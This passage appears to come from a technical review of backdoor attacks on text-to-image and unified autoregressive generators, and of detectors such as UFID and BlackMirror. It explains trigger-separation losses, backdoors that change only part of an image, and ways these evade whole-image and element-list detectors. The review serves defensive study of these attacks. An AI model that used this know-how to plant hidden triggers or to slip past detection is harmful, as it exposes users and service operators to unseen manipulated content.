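When the researchers simply trained an adapter on poisoned pictures, the attack worked on only 5.4% of triggered prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% with the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They think this is because "car" and "cool car" have almost the same embedding, but the adapter has to produce completely different pictures for them. A low-rank adapter is good at broad, smooth changes but bad at producing sharply different outputs for similar embeddings.

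MasqLoRA therefore moves the trigger phrase away from its neighbour first. It adds the loss

(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²,

where s_p is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding and that of the target, "cat", and s_n is its similarity to "car". The loss is smallest when the trigger points in the same direction as "cat" and in the opposite direction to "car". The training also gives extra weight to the early denoising steps for the poisoned pictures, because those steps fix the large shapes.

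With these additions, the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on XL. Too much weight on the embedding loss exposed the attack, because the adapter began to draw cats for plain "car". A second set of adapters, advertised as art styles, produced prohibited content, such as violence, when the prompt also contained "high-quality". These worked 75.1% to 88.1% of the time.

Users often load several adapters at once. With four backdoored object adapters, the attack's success rate fell only to 91.6%. With four style adapters, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and results on ordinary prompts also got worse.

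MasqLoRA replaces an object, so the change is partial by design. The researchers measured success with the prompt "a photo of a cool car", which mentions no other objects or setting. The 99.8% success rate is therefore good evidence that a cat appears, but it provides very little evidence of what happens to the rest of a detailed scene.

### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 processes each prompt with three text encoders: two versions of CLIP, CLIP-L and CLIP-G, and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. If only one encoder is poisoned, the other two might counteract the backdoor. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues applied the Rickrolling losses to each encoder separately and tried every combination. They then repeated the attack on the smallest combination that worked, using adapters with at most 0.2% as many trainable weights as the encoders have in total.

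| Target | Encoders the attacker has to poison | Success with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Object, such as dog to cat | CLIP-G | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% |
| Action, such as pointing | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 77% |
| The whole prompt | All three | 99% |

Partial changes required poisoning fewer encoders than replacing the whole scene did. Poisoning both CLIP encoders replaced the scene in only 70% of cases, and the attack had to poison T5-XXL to reach 98%. A clean encoder probably keeps supplying the original scene, which would hinder a whole-prompt attack and help a partial one. This can only be part of the explanation, because the two clean encoders in the object attack also keep supplying "dog", and the model still draws the cat.

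Actions were the hardest target. Even with all three encoders poisoned, the model turned "pointing" into an action with physical contact only 76% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations between objects depend partly on the image network, which their attack doesn't modify.

The evidence that the other content survives is indirect. Images from the object attack had an average CLIP score of 26.87 against the edited prompt, compared with 26.77 for the clean model. These similar scores suggest that the other content is preserved, but a single score for the whole image could stay high even if a minor detail were lost.

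*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* puts the change in the program code that comes with a model. Inside the text encoder, the altered code replaces an internal signal h with

h + s·T(x),

where T(x) is 1 if prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The vector s points from the average signal for harmless prompts towards the average signal for similar prompts that include the attacker's concept. Without the trigger, the model computes exactly what it did before.

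The researchers chose addition over projecting the signal onto the target direction, which would discard information about composition and style. Their sample images keep the original setting, but the researchers didn't measure how much of it survives. When the target was violence and the prompts were everyday captions, a vision-language model detected violence in 27.0% of triggered images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52.4% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91.4% from FLUX-1. Both newer models include a T5 encoder, and the researchers suggest that richer text processing amplifies the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning can't remove the trigger check, which is fixed code with no weights to adjust.

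### Several backdoors in one model

One model can hold several partial changes. Zhai and colleagues put a patch, an object and a style backdoor into the same U-Net, each with its own trigger. The patch backdoor succeeded 98.1% of the time, the object backdoor 61.8% and the style backdoor 72.9%, close to the rates for separate models. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one text encoder. Similarity scores hardly changed for backdoors that altered one attribute, but got worse for those that replaced the whole prompt.

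*Awakening the Hydra* tests a harder case, in which eight attackers modify the same model one after another and add up to 500 object replacements between them. Their changes can interfere with each other, so that triggers stop working and ordinary images become badly degraded. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, based on human judgments of 100 images per model. "Ordinary prompts" is the share of images generated without a trigger that matched the prompt.

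| Attack | Success, 50 replacements | Success, 500 replacements | Ordinary prompts, 50 | Ordinary prompts, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Rickrolling | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% |

EvilEdit's numbers may be unreliable because the paper reports identical figures for three different sets of test prompts. The decline is still plausible because every edit changes the same matrices.

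Hydra avoids most of the interference in two ways. It searches a list of rare words for triggers that move the source concept towards the target and disturb other concepts as little as possible. It also fills the gap in BadT2I's objective by training on prompts that contain the trigger in a harmless context, paired with their normal pictures. With random triggers and the same training, the attack's success rate was still 92.5%, but the share of ordinary prompts drawn correctly dropped to 45.3%.

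Hydra's backdoors are meant to change only part of an image, and sample pictures from long prompts show the source object replaced while the people, actions and setting mostly remain. As with MasqLoRA, the success rate measures only whether the target appeared. Further fine-tuning gradually weakened the backdoors, and adjusting all the weights weakened them more than training an adapter did.

### Unified autoregressive models

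Unified autoregressive models, a newer kind of generator, turn text and images into sequences of tokens and produce them one at a time with a single network, instead of using denoising. This lets them generate a picture and then write about it. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, Liquid and Janus-Pro. Their triggers include everyday words. "Tasty" adds McDonald's branding to the picture, "cool" adds smoking and "proud" adds a rainbow flag.

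The version that alters the model's weights closely resembles BadT2I. A frozen clean model receives "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster", and the model under attack receives the same words with the trigger in place of "McDonald's". Training brings the attacked model's predictions for each image token closer to the clean model's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The bus shelter is in both prompts, so it stays in the image. In another version, the attacker only contributes poisoned data, which made up 1% of the training examples.

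When the attack targeted only the picture, altering the weights succeeded on 45.4% to 81.1% of triggered prompts with Liquid and 25.6% to 43.8% with Janus-Pro. Poisoning the data succeeded on 34.4% to 69.6% with Liquid and 40.2% to 86.0% with Janus-Pro. When the prompt did not contain the trigger, the target appeared in at most 3.2% of images.

These are partial changes because the attack adds one thing to a scene that otherwise comes from the prompt, though Braun and colleagues did not measure how much of the scene survives. The least successful target in the poisoned-data attacks was an invented pear logo, with a success rate of 34.4% to 41.4%. This fits the earlier explanation for BadT2I's patches, since a logo that has to appear on a poster in one picture and a cup in another is much harder to learn than the same pixels in a fixed corner.

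The altered picture can also affect the text a model writes. Braun and colleagues trained Liquid and Janus-Pro to follow a picture containing the target with a matching message, such as a link to a website, so the trigger produces the altered picture and the picture then prompts the message. Both appeared together in up to 65.1% of cases with Liquid and 90.3% with Janus-Pro. For attacks through poisoned data, they found that a developer can stop the picture from prompting the message by using the same image-text pairs to train the model both to generate images from text and to write text from images. With Liquid and an anarchy symbol as the target, this cut the rate at which both appeared from 57.2% to 2.4%, but the trigger still alters the picture.

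## Why scores for the whole image miss a partial change

The simplest way to screen prompts on a hosted service is to give each one a single score. The score can measure how closely several pictures from the same prompt resemble each other, or how well one picture matches its prompt. Both scores can catch attacks that replace the whole picture, but most partial changes barely change them.

### The argument behind UFID

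UFID, a black-box detector presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, generates pictures from several altered copies of a prompt and rejects the prompt if the pictures are too much alike. Guan and colleagues justify this with a causal argument. They set it out for generators that start from random noise without a prompt, and then extend it to prompts:

- In a clean model, the input determines the picture, so a slightly different input gives a noticeably different picture.
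- In a backdoored model, the attacker both puts the trigger into the input and ties it to the target. The attack is a common cause of the two (a "confounder"), which creates a second path from input to picture.
- This second path dominates, and the rest of the input has only a minor influence.
- A small alteration leaves the trigger intact, so the altered input still leads to the target.

If all four premises hold, pictures generated from altered copies of a prompt that contains the trigger will look alike, while those from altered copies of a harmless prompt will differ.

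Guan and colleagues add a proof for generators without prompts, assuming that the pictures follow a Gaussian distribution. Let σ_c be the variance of the clean pictures and σ_b the variance of the backdoored ones. Altering the input multiplies the variance of its noise by ρ², and according to their lemma this divides the variance of the pictures by ρ² in both cases. They assume that σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ² and conclude that

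σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² ≥ 1.

This result is the proof's own assumption divided by ρ². The proof assumes that clean images vary more than backdoored ones, which may not hold when the backdoor changes only part of the image. With ρ² = 2, the value used in the paper, altering the input halves the difference between the two variances, so the difference must exist before the input is altered.

The UFID paper states this assumption in a remark on where the method applies, and says that the method will perform less well when backdoored pictures are as varied as clean ones, citing BadT2I as the example.

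### How UFID scores a prompt

Guan and colleagues can't add a little noise to a sentence, so they append random phrases to it, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The default is four altered prompts, which together with the original give five pictures. CLIP's image encoder f turns each picture y into a vector, and the score is

DS = Σ_{m<n} cos(f(y_m), f(y_n)) / (M(M − 1)),

where M is the number of altered prompts. Apart from a constant factor, this is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures. If DS is above a threshold τ, the service rejects the prompt. Otherwise the user receives the picture from the original prompt.

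The defender generates a picture from each of 20 harmless prompts, calculates each picture's average similarity to the other 19, and uses the highest average as the threshold τ. This choice is slightly odd because τ comes from pictures of different prompts, while DS comes from variants of a single prompt. Two pictures of a dog on a bench usually resemble each other more than either resembles a picture of a kitchen. If the 20 prompts are varied, τ could therefore be low enough to cause many false alarms, although the appended phrases partly counteract this.

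In its own tests, UFID did worse against attacks that left more of the picture free to vary. Guan and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two narrow collections, captioned celebrity portraits and captioned Pokémon drawings, where most pictures are fairly similar anyway. For VillanDiffusion, which returns a fixed picture, AUC was 0.96 on the portraits and 0.94 on the drawings. For the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, it was 0.90 and 0.91. It fell to 0.87 on both collections for Rickrolling's black-and-white attack, and to 0.82 and 0.81 for a personalisation attack that turns a dog into a toy cat.

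The scores also depend heavily on the image encoder. For VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon drawings, replacing CLIP with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.64. The attacker's picture was the same in both tests. An encoder trained on photographs probably represents all Pokémon drawings similarly, which would make the triggered ones harder to distinguish.

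### The premise that fails

With BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, the trigger still works after phrases are appended to the prompt, as UFID requires, but it controls only the animal. The bench, the light and the viewpoint still depend on the rest of the prompt and the starting noise, as they do in a clean model. This contradicts the premise that the rest of the input has only a minor influence. Adding "Kitchen Dish Washer" will change the scene about as much for a triggered prompt as for a harmless one.

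A backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat doesn't make even the animal more uniform across pictures. The clean model draws a dog in almost every picture because "dog" is in the prompt, and the backdoored model draws a cat instead. Cats vary in breed, colour and pose about as much as dogs do. If the attack sometimes fails, the pictures will include both cats and dogs, which could make them more varied than the pictures from a harmless prompt.

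Li and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they compared UFID with their own detector, BlackMirror. The table gives the average similarity between images generated from variations of a prompt.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | Harmless prompts | Triggered prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole prompt, replaced by one about a cat | 0.7989 | 0.9308 | 0.1319 |
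| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 0.8167 | 0.9446 | 0.1279 |
| BadT2I | Patch | 0.7484 | 0.7667 | 0.0183 |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 0.7484 | 0.7643 | 0.0159 |
| BadT2I | Dog to cat | 0.7484 | 0.7569 | 0.0085 |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 0.7989 | 0.8063 | 0.0074 |

Replacing the whole scene raised the similarity by about 0.13, while no partial change raised it by as much as 0.02. Scores for harmless prompts ranged from 0.7484 to 0.8167, a spread nearly four times the largest rise from a partial change. On average, BadT2I's triggered pictures were less alike than the harmless pictures in the VillanDiffusion test, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many of those harmless pictures.

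Generating more pictures for each prompt would make the prompt's average score more precise, but a defender with no clean copy of the model still wouldn't know what that average would have been without the backdoor.

The small rise for the patch is about what its size, a sixteenth of the picture, would suggest. Suppose that image similarity were a plain average over sixteen equal regions, one of which always contained the same patch. That region would have a similarity of 1 and the others would stay at 0.7484, which gives

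(15 × 0.7484 + 1) / 16 = 0.7641.

Li and colleagues measured 0.7667. CLIP doesn't actually average over regions, so the close agreement is partly luck.

The dog-to-cat change raised similarity by only about half as much as the patch, probably because the patch fixes a corner of the image that used to vary, whereas the prompt had already fixed the kind of animal. Similarity hardly rose with Rickrolling's black-and-white attack, which is harder to explain because removing colour should also remove some variation. Guan and colleagues may have got a much better result for this attack because their collections were narrow. If most pictures are portraits, colour could account for more of the difference between them.

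### How UFID performs on partial and fixed-image attacks

In Li and colleagues' tests, UFID flagged 76% of triggered prompts and 52% of harmless ones for BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack. The figures were 84% and 60% for the patch, and 88% and 60% for BadT2I's black-and-white style. For Rickrolling's black-and-white attack, UFID flagged 65% of triggered prompts and 68% of harmless ones, so a flag was no evidence of a trigger.

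UFID's F1 scores for the three BadT2I attacks were 66.7% for the object, 68.9% for the patch and 71.0% for the style. Half the prompts in this test contained a trigger, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 66.7%, from a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

Other researchers found the same pattern, though papers disagree about UFID's exact accuracy. In tests for *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, UFID detected 85.8% of triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion, 46.5% for BadT2I, 37.0% for EvilEdit and 28.5% for a personalisation attack. The figure for a model without a backdoor was 18.7%. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes a defence that works on the prompt text, also describes UFID as effective when an attack takes over the entire image and less effective when it changes only parts.

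UFID has an advantage on fixed-image attacks. In Li and colleagues' main test with VillanDiffusion, its F1 was 90.9%, compared with 80.0% for BlackMirror, which looks for changed objects, patches and styles. UFID raised no false alarms, while BlackMirror flagged 28% of the harmless prompts. When every triggered picture is nearly the same, comparing whole pictures makes sense and avoids the mistakes of a vision-language model.

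UFID's advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues tried a different fixed picture. It still caught 96% of the triggered prompts but also flagged 66% of the harmless ones. Its F1 fell to 73.9%, while BlackMirror's rose to 94.1%. The triggered pictures were evidently still alike, but UFID had trouble separating them from harmless pictures.

Guan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about UFID and tries to make the triggered pictures more varied. They mixed ordinary pictures into the training targets of a backdoor that produces a fixed picture of Mickey Mouse. UFID's performance fell as the share of ordinary pictures rose, but the generated pictures soon stopped resembling Mickey Mouse. An attacker who wants one particular picture therefore makes the backdoor less successful by adding variety. This trade-off offers little protection against partial changes, because an attacker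 who only wants a cat in place of a dog loses nothing when the rest of the scene varies.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

UFID does not check whether a picture shows what the user asked for. If the prompt contains "dog" and the picture shows a cat, the mismatch should lower the CLIP similarity between them. Li and colleagues tested a baseline that flags a prompt when this similarity falls below a threshold. It needs only one picture per prompt, so it takes much less computation than UFID.

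| Attack | What the trigger changes | Harmless prompts | Triggered prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation (PaaS) | Dog to cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 0.1029 |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 0.0941 |
| Rickrolling | Whole prompt, replaced by one about a cat | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | 0.0677 |
| EvilEdit | Dog to cat | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | 0.0399 |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 0.0282 |
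| BadT2I | Dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 0.0160 |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.0016 |
| BadT2I | Patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.0003 |

Three attacks in the table turn a dog into a cat and aim to keep the rest of the scene, but the whole-image score falls more than six times as far for PaaS as for BadT2I. The difference seems to come mainly from the scenery, since PaaS destroyed most of the scene in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, while BadT2I preserved most of it. A detector that uses this fall to catch PaaS is mostly responding to lost scenery, such as the missing umbrella.

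EvilEdit fits this explanation less well. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it preserved slightly more of the scene than BadT2I, yet its similarity fell by more than twice as much. It also succeeded more often, which may matter because a picture in which the attack fails still shows a dog and still matches the prompt.

A rough model shows why one changed noun has so little effect. Suppose a prompt mentions n things and the score is the average of how well the picture matches each of them. If the trigger lowers one match from a to b, the score falls by

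(a − b)/n.

VillanDiffusion gives an idea of how large a − b can be. Its fixed picture has almost nothing to do with the prompt, yet the similarity is still 0.1979, only about 0.09 below that of a matching picture. If a complete mismatch lowers the score by roughly 0.1, losing one of four things entirely would lower it by about 0.025. A cat is only a partial mismatch for "dog", since both are furry, four-legged animals that might plausibly sit in an umbrella, so BadT2I's fall of 0.016 is unsurprising. CLIP doesn't score each noun separately, so the average is only an approximation, but the dilution should be similar, and it gets worse with longer prompts.

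The patch and style attacks don't conflict with anything in the prompt, so a score that compares the whole image with the prompt may have no mismatch to detect.

The detection results are just as uneven. The CLIP threshold had an F1 of 82.8% for PaaS, but only 56.0% for BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, 50.0% for its patch attack and 38.1% for its style attack. When Li and colleagues used PaaS to turn a backpack into a clock, the threshold reached 94.3%, above BlackMirror's 85.7%. But it caught only 16% of the triggered prompts when BadT2I turned a motorbike into a bicycle, probably because a bicycle closely matches the word "motorbike".

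### Combining the two scores

In the extended version of their paper, Guan and colleagues tested UFID on BadT2I directly and found that the scores of triggered and harmless prompts could hardly be told apart. They then subtracted the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture, which gives

(M − 1) · DS − cos(u, v),

where u and v are CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, and the factor M − 1 brings the two terms to a similar scale. A prompt now looks suspicious if its pictures are alike or fail to match the text. With 100 prompts written by ChatGPT for each attack, they report an AUC of 0.90 for the patch, 0.94 for the object and 0.86 for the style.

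These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' measurements, in which neither term changed much for BadT2I. Shorter prompts might explain the result for objects, because a single noun would then carry more weight, but they wouldn't explain the result for patches, where prompt similarity changed by only 0.0003 in Li and colleagues' test. Until someone repeats the experiment on varied prompts, it is weak evidence that adding two whole-image scores solves the problem.

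### Scoring regions separately

If the rest of the scene dilutes a partial change, scoring each region of the image separately should help. When Li and colleagues tried this with CLIP, the average F1 over all the attacks they tested rose from 65.6% to 71.1%, still well below BlackMirror's 89.5%.

| Type of attack | CLIP on the whole picture | CLIP on regions |
|---|---|---|
| Object replacement | 73.8% | 81.2% |
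| Patch | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Style | 51.7% | 50.8% |

Objects and patches occupy a limited area, so a score for that area should include less of the unchanged scene. A style affects every region equally, so scoring regions separately does not isolate it. The improvement for patches is also less useful than it looks, because 66.7% is again the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt. The average for objects includes PaaS and the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, both of which damage much more of the image than the object.

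Scores for smaller regions are also hard to interpret. Even in a clean picture, a region that shows only the road matches "a dog sits in an umbrella on the road" poorly, so a low score there is little evidence of an attack. The defender has to know which words each region should match, and no words in the prompt describe a patch that the backdoor adds.

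## Comparing the prompt with the image element by element

BlackMirror, a detector that Li and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, turns the prompt and the image into two lists of named things and compares the lists, so it does not have to match words to image regions. It needs no training, no access to the generator's weights and no clean copy of the generator.

An instruction-response deviation is an entry that appears on only one of the lists, because the image either contains something the prompt doesn't mention or lacks something the prompt asked for. Harmless images often contain such deviations, since prompts rarely describe the whole scene. A prompt for a dog on a road, for example, may not mention the trees. BlackMirror's second step therefore measures the stability of each deviation, meaning how consistently it reappears when other parts of the prompt change. Deviations caused by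 a backdoor should persist as long as the trigger is in the prompt, while accidental ones should usually disappear.

The defender has to decide beforehand what kinds of change to look for. BlackMirror runs separate checks for objects, patches and styles, and rejects the prompt if any of them finds a stable deviation.

### Listing the objects

A language model, Qwen-8B, reads the prompt and lists the visible objects it names. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then looks at the image and answers the question "What objects are in the image?". Its answer varies from run to run, so BlackMirror asks K times and keeps an object o only if at least half of the answers include it:

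O_res = { o : Σᵢ 1[o ∈ Oᵢ] ≥ ⌈K/2⌉ },

where Oᵢ is the list from answer i, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The published settings produce five answers, so an object needs three votes.

The vote relies on the attacker's change being easy to see. A cat in the middle of the picture should appear in nearly every answer, while a fence in the background may appear in only one. In Li and colleagues' tests on object replacement, voting lowered the false positive rate by about 5 percentage points on average. It also saved about 4 seconds per prompt, because fewer doubtful objects went on to the second step. Voting is used only for the image, because the prompt is short and leaving out an object it names could mean missing the one the backdoor replaces.

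The two models may use different names for the same thing, such as "road" and "street". The language model therefore compares names in pairs and decides whether they refer to the same concept. Its instructions are to merge two names if they are synonyms, if one refers to a subset or typical example of the other, or if the things they refer to look the same in most images.

If O_ins is the list from the prompt, the comparison gives three groups:

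- Matched objects: O_safe = O_ins ∩ O_res
- New objects: O_new = O_res \ O_safe
- Lost objects: O_lost = O_ins \ O_safe

New and lost objects are the deviations that BlackMirror goes on to test.

### Testing whether a deviation persists

BlackMirror creates variants of the prompt by randomly deleting matched objects while keeping the words for lost objects, then generates N images from these variants. The deletions change the scene but should leave the trigger in place. They can also remove a benign cause of a deviation. For example, roads often have trees beside them, so deleting the road from the prompt makes a tree less likely to appear.

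For each deviation, the vision-language model looks at every new image and answers "Does this image contain a [object]?". BlackMirror turns the model's internal scores for the two possible answers, l_yes and l_no, into a probability:

sᵢ(o) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no)).

The stability of a new object is its average probability of being present, and the stability of a lost object is its average probability of being absent:

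s_new(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(o)

s_lost(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ(o)).

The prompt's final score is the highest stability of any deviation. BlackMirror flags the prompt if this score exceeds a threshold τ. The default settings are N = 5 and τ = 0.999.

Taking the highest value means that one changed object is enough to flag the image, however many others match the prompt. In a whole-image score, the matching objects dilute the effect of the changed one.

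### The dog in the umbrella

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "a dog sits in an opened umbrella on the road", preceded by BadT2I's invisible trigger. The language model extracts a dog, an umbrella and a road from the prompt, and the vision-language model identifies a cat, an umbrella, a road and a tree in the image. The umbrella and the road match, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is missing.

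The variants might include "a dog sits on the road" and "a dog sits in an opened umbrella". Suppose the vision-language model gives the following probabilities for five new images. The numbers are invented.

| Deviation | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |
| Tree present | 0.9991 | 0.0300 | 0.9987 | 0.0100 | 0.1200 | 0.4316 |
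| Dog absent | 0.9995 | 0.9998 | 0.9960 | 0.9997 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 |

The cat's average is above 0.999, which alone is enough for BlackMirror to flag the prompt. The tree appears in only two of the five images, and its average is far below the threshold. None of the images shows a dog, but the missing dog's average falls just short of the threshold because the vision-language model's confidence was slightly lower for the third image.

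The result also tells the operator what the backdoor seems to do. UFID's similarity score can only show that something is suspicious.

### Patches and styles

For patches, the vision-language model checks whether any region of the image looks pasted in or inconsistent with the rest. The language model checks whether the prompt specifies a patch, logo, watermark or QR code. A patch that the prompt doesn't specify is a deviation.

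The vision-language model classifies the image's style as oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black and white, cyberpunk, pixel art or "none". The language model then compares this label with any style named in the prompt.

Both checks reuse the images that BlackMirror generates for the object check, so they add little computation. They also use a much lower threshold than the object check. A patch or style counts as stable if "yes" scores higher than "no", meaning the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. In the paper's illustrations, the probability is 0.873 for a patch and 0.919 for a black-and-white style, and neither would pass the object threshold.

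### Results

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against eight attacks, and then repeated the tests with a second set of targets.

| Attack | First target | Recall | False positive rate | Second target | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | Dog to cat | 90.0% | 14.3% | Motorbike to bicycle | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| EvilEdit | Cat to zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% | Dog to cat | 90.5% | 10.3% |
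| PaaS | Dog to cat | 95.7% | 0.0% | Backpack to clock | 90.0% | 13.3% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Dog to cat | 100% | 4.0% | Dog to bird | 100% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 100% | 28.1% | Another fixed image | 96.0% | 8.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | Landscape | 96.0% | 16.0% | Letter M | 100% | 24.0% |
| Rickrolling, style | Black and white | 100% | 20.0% | Pixel art | 100% | 4.0% |
| BadT2I, style | Black and white | 96.0% | 28.0% | Oil painting | 92.0% | 4.0% |
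| Average | | 95.42% | 15.09% | | 90.06% | 10.96% |

BlackMirror's average F1 was 89.46% for the first set and 88.49% for the second, compared with 72.29% and 58.72% for UFID. BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt, only about 6% longer than UFID, because generating images takes most of the time in both methods. On average, about three deviations per prompt needed checking in the second step.

When Li and colleagues removed the second step, the false positive rate rose to an average of 93.06% and reached 100% in seven of the eight tests. Almost every harmless image contained something the prompt didn't mention or lacked something it did, so a deviation in a single image is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

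Asking the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to do the whole job directly gave an average F1 of 69.32%, slightly below UFID's. It scored 77.85% for object replacement, but only 54.44% for patches and 56.89% for styles. BlackMirror scored 92.12%, 90.57% and 88.31% on the same attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from their procedure, not the underlying model. That seems broadly right, though they don't give the wording of the direct question or say how many images the model was given. If it was given only one, some of BlackMirror's advantage comes from having five more images.

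### How strict the threshold is

An average above 0.999 over five images leaves almost no room for an exception. Even if four images score exactly 1, the fifth has to score more than

5 × 0.999 − 4 = 0.995.

The cat is therefore not flagged if even one image lacks it, or if the vision-language model is only 99% sure of the cat in a single image where it is plainly visible. The result depends on the model's confidence as well as on how stable the change is.

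This ought to be a serious problem for attacks that don't always work. Zhai and colleagues found that BadT2I turned a motorbike into a bicycle in 73% of triggered images. If the images were independent, the change would appear in all five only

0.73⁵ ≈ 21%

of the time. For dog to cat, which succeeded in 65.8% of images, the figure would be 12%.

BlackMirror nevertheless caught 90% of the triggered dog-to-cat prompts, so the images can't be independent draws at that rate. One explanation is that the backdoor works almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others. In the extreme case, 73% of prompts would always produce the bicycle and 27% never would, so all five images would agree for every prompt. The 90% figure would then cover mainly prompts on which the backdoor is reliable, because Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as an attack only if its image showed the target.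 Deleting objects may help too, if the attack works better on short, simple prompts.

A backdoor that acted at random would be much harder for BlackMirror to catch. If the change appeared in half of the images regardless of the prompt, all five images would show it about 3% of the time. The backdoor would be less reliable, but an attacker who wants a logo to appear in a good share of a website's pictures might not mind.

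Lowering the threshold would catch such attacks at the price of more false alarms. Li and colleagues tried five thresholds on BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 35.7% |
| 0.99 | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.999 | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.9999 | 50.0% | 14.3% |

Recall rises between thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999, but raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores can't increase the number of flags, so these rows probably don't all come from the same scores. The drop at the bottom of the table is more informative because it shows that many of the triggered prompts score between 0.999 and 0.9999. A small shift in the vision-language model's confidence could therefore cut recall almost by half. Recall was less sensitive for the other object attacks in this comparison, falling from 95.7% to 91.3% for PaaS and staying at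 100% for Rickrolling.

### Changes that leave the two lists the same

BlackMirror can detect a change only if the change makes the image's description differ from the prompt's. Replacing a dog with a cat usually produces two deviations, a missing dog and a new cat, and one alone is often enough to detect the change. For example, if the prompt is "a dog chases a cat" and the image shows two cats, the cat isn't new, but the dog is still missing.

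BlackMirror catches styles and patches, such as a landscape pasted in the corner, because the prompt didn't ask for them. This doesn't work for a feature that must appear in some form, such as a person's age. Baldness adds no object to the list, so BlackMirror would miss the bald president in Naseh and colleagues' attack.

The rule for merging similar names combines two names if one thing is a subset of the other, which can hide a change that contradicts the prompt. This may explain the low recall when BadT2I turned a motorbike into a bicycle. The published percentages correspond to 13 of 25 triggered prompts detected, while recall in every other test was above 85%. Li and colleagues called the target a "bike", and in everyday English a motorbike is a kind of bike. If the language model merged the two names, it would have treated the bicycle as the requested motorbike, leaving no deviation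 to test. None of the other pairs, such as backpack and clock or cat and zebra, overlaps in this way.

This explanation is an inference, because Li and colleagues don't report which step caused the 12 prompts to be missed. The ambiguous word could also have affected how they labelled successful attacks, which they did by asking a vision-language model whether the image contained the target. If the image showed an ordinary motorbike, the model might well answer that it contained a "bike". The failed attack would then count as a success, and BlackMirror's correct finding that nothing was wrong would count as a miss. Looking at the 12 images would distinguish the two explanations, since bicycles would point to the merging rule and motorbikes to faulty labels. A weak attack is a less likely cause, because Zhai and colleagues found that this backdoor worked more often than the dog-to-cat one.

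A stricter merging rule could make BlackMirror flag harmless prompts. Suppose a user asks for a puppy and the vision-language model lists a "dog". If the rule kept the two apart, BlackMirror would count "dog" as a new object, find it in all five variants, and flag the prompt. The rule has to allow for different names but still notice an unrequested bicycle, and no single setting is likely to do both well for every pair of objects.

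### What the vision-language model can see and name

A list of objects leaves out their number, colour, position and actions. BackdoorDM includes an attack that turns "dog" into "three dogs", but the prompt and the image would both give the list "dog". The attack in *Tuning Just Enough* that turns pointing into physical contact would also leave the list unchanged.

The style check has a similar limit. It recognises six styles, and Li and colleagues tested only attacks that targeted styles on that list, so their results don't show how it would handle another style, such as stained glass. For patches, the vision-language model looks for something that seems out of place. That description fits a landscape pasted into a corner much better than a logo printed neatly on a coffee cup. The object check might catch the logo if the model lists it, but Li and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

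The vision-language model also makes mistakes about things it has been told to look for. Researchers who measure how well generators follow prompts rely on the same kind of judge, and their work gives some idea of its accuracy. They mostly use question-based tests, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the image. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, compare three versions:

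- TIFA uses a language model to break the prompt into N questions. The score is the share that the vision-language model answers as expected.
- VQAScore asks one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and uses the probability of "yes".
- Soft-TIFA asks one question for each element of the prompt and averages the probabilities of the expected answers.

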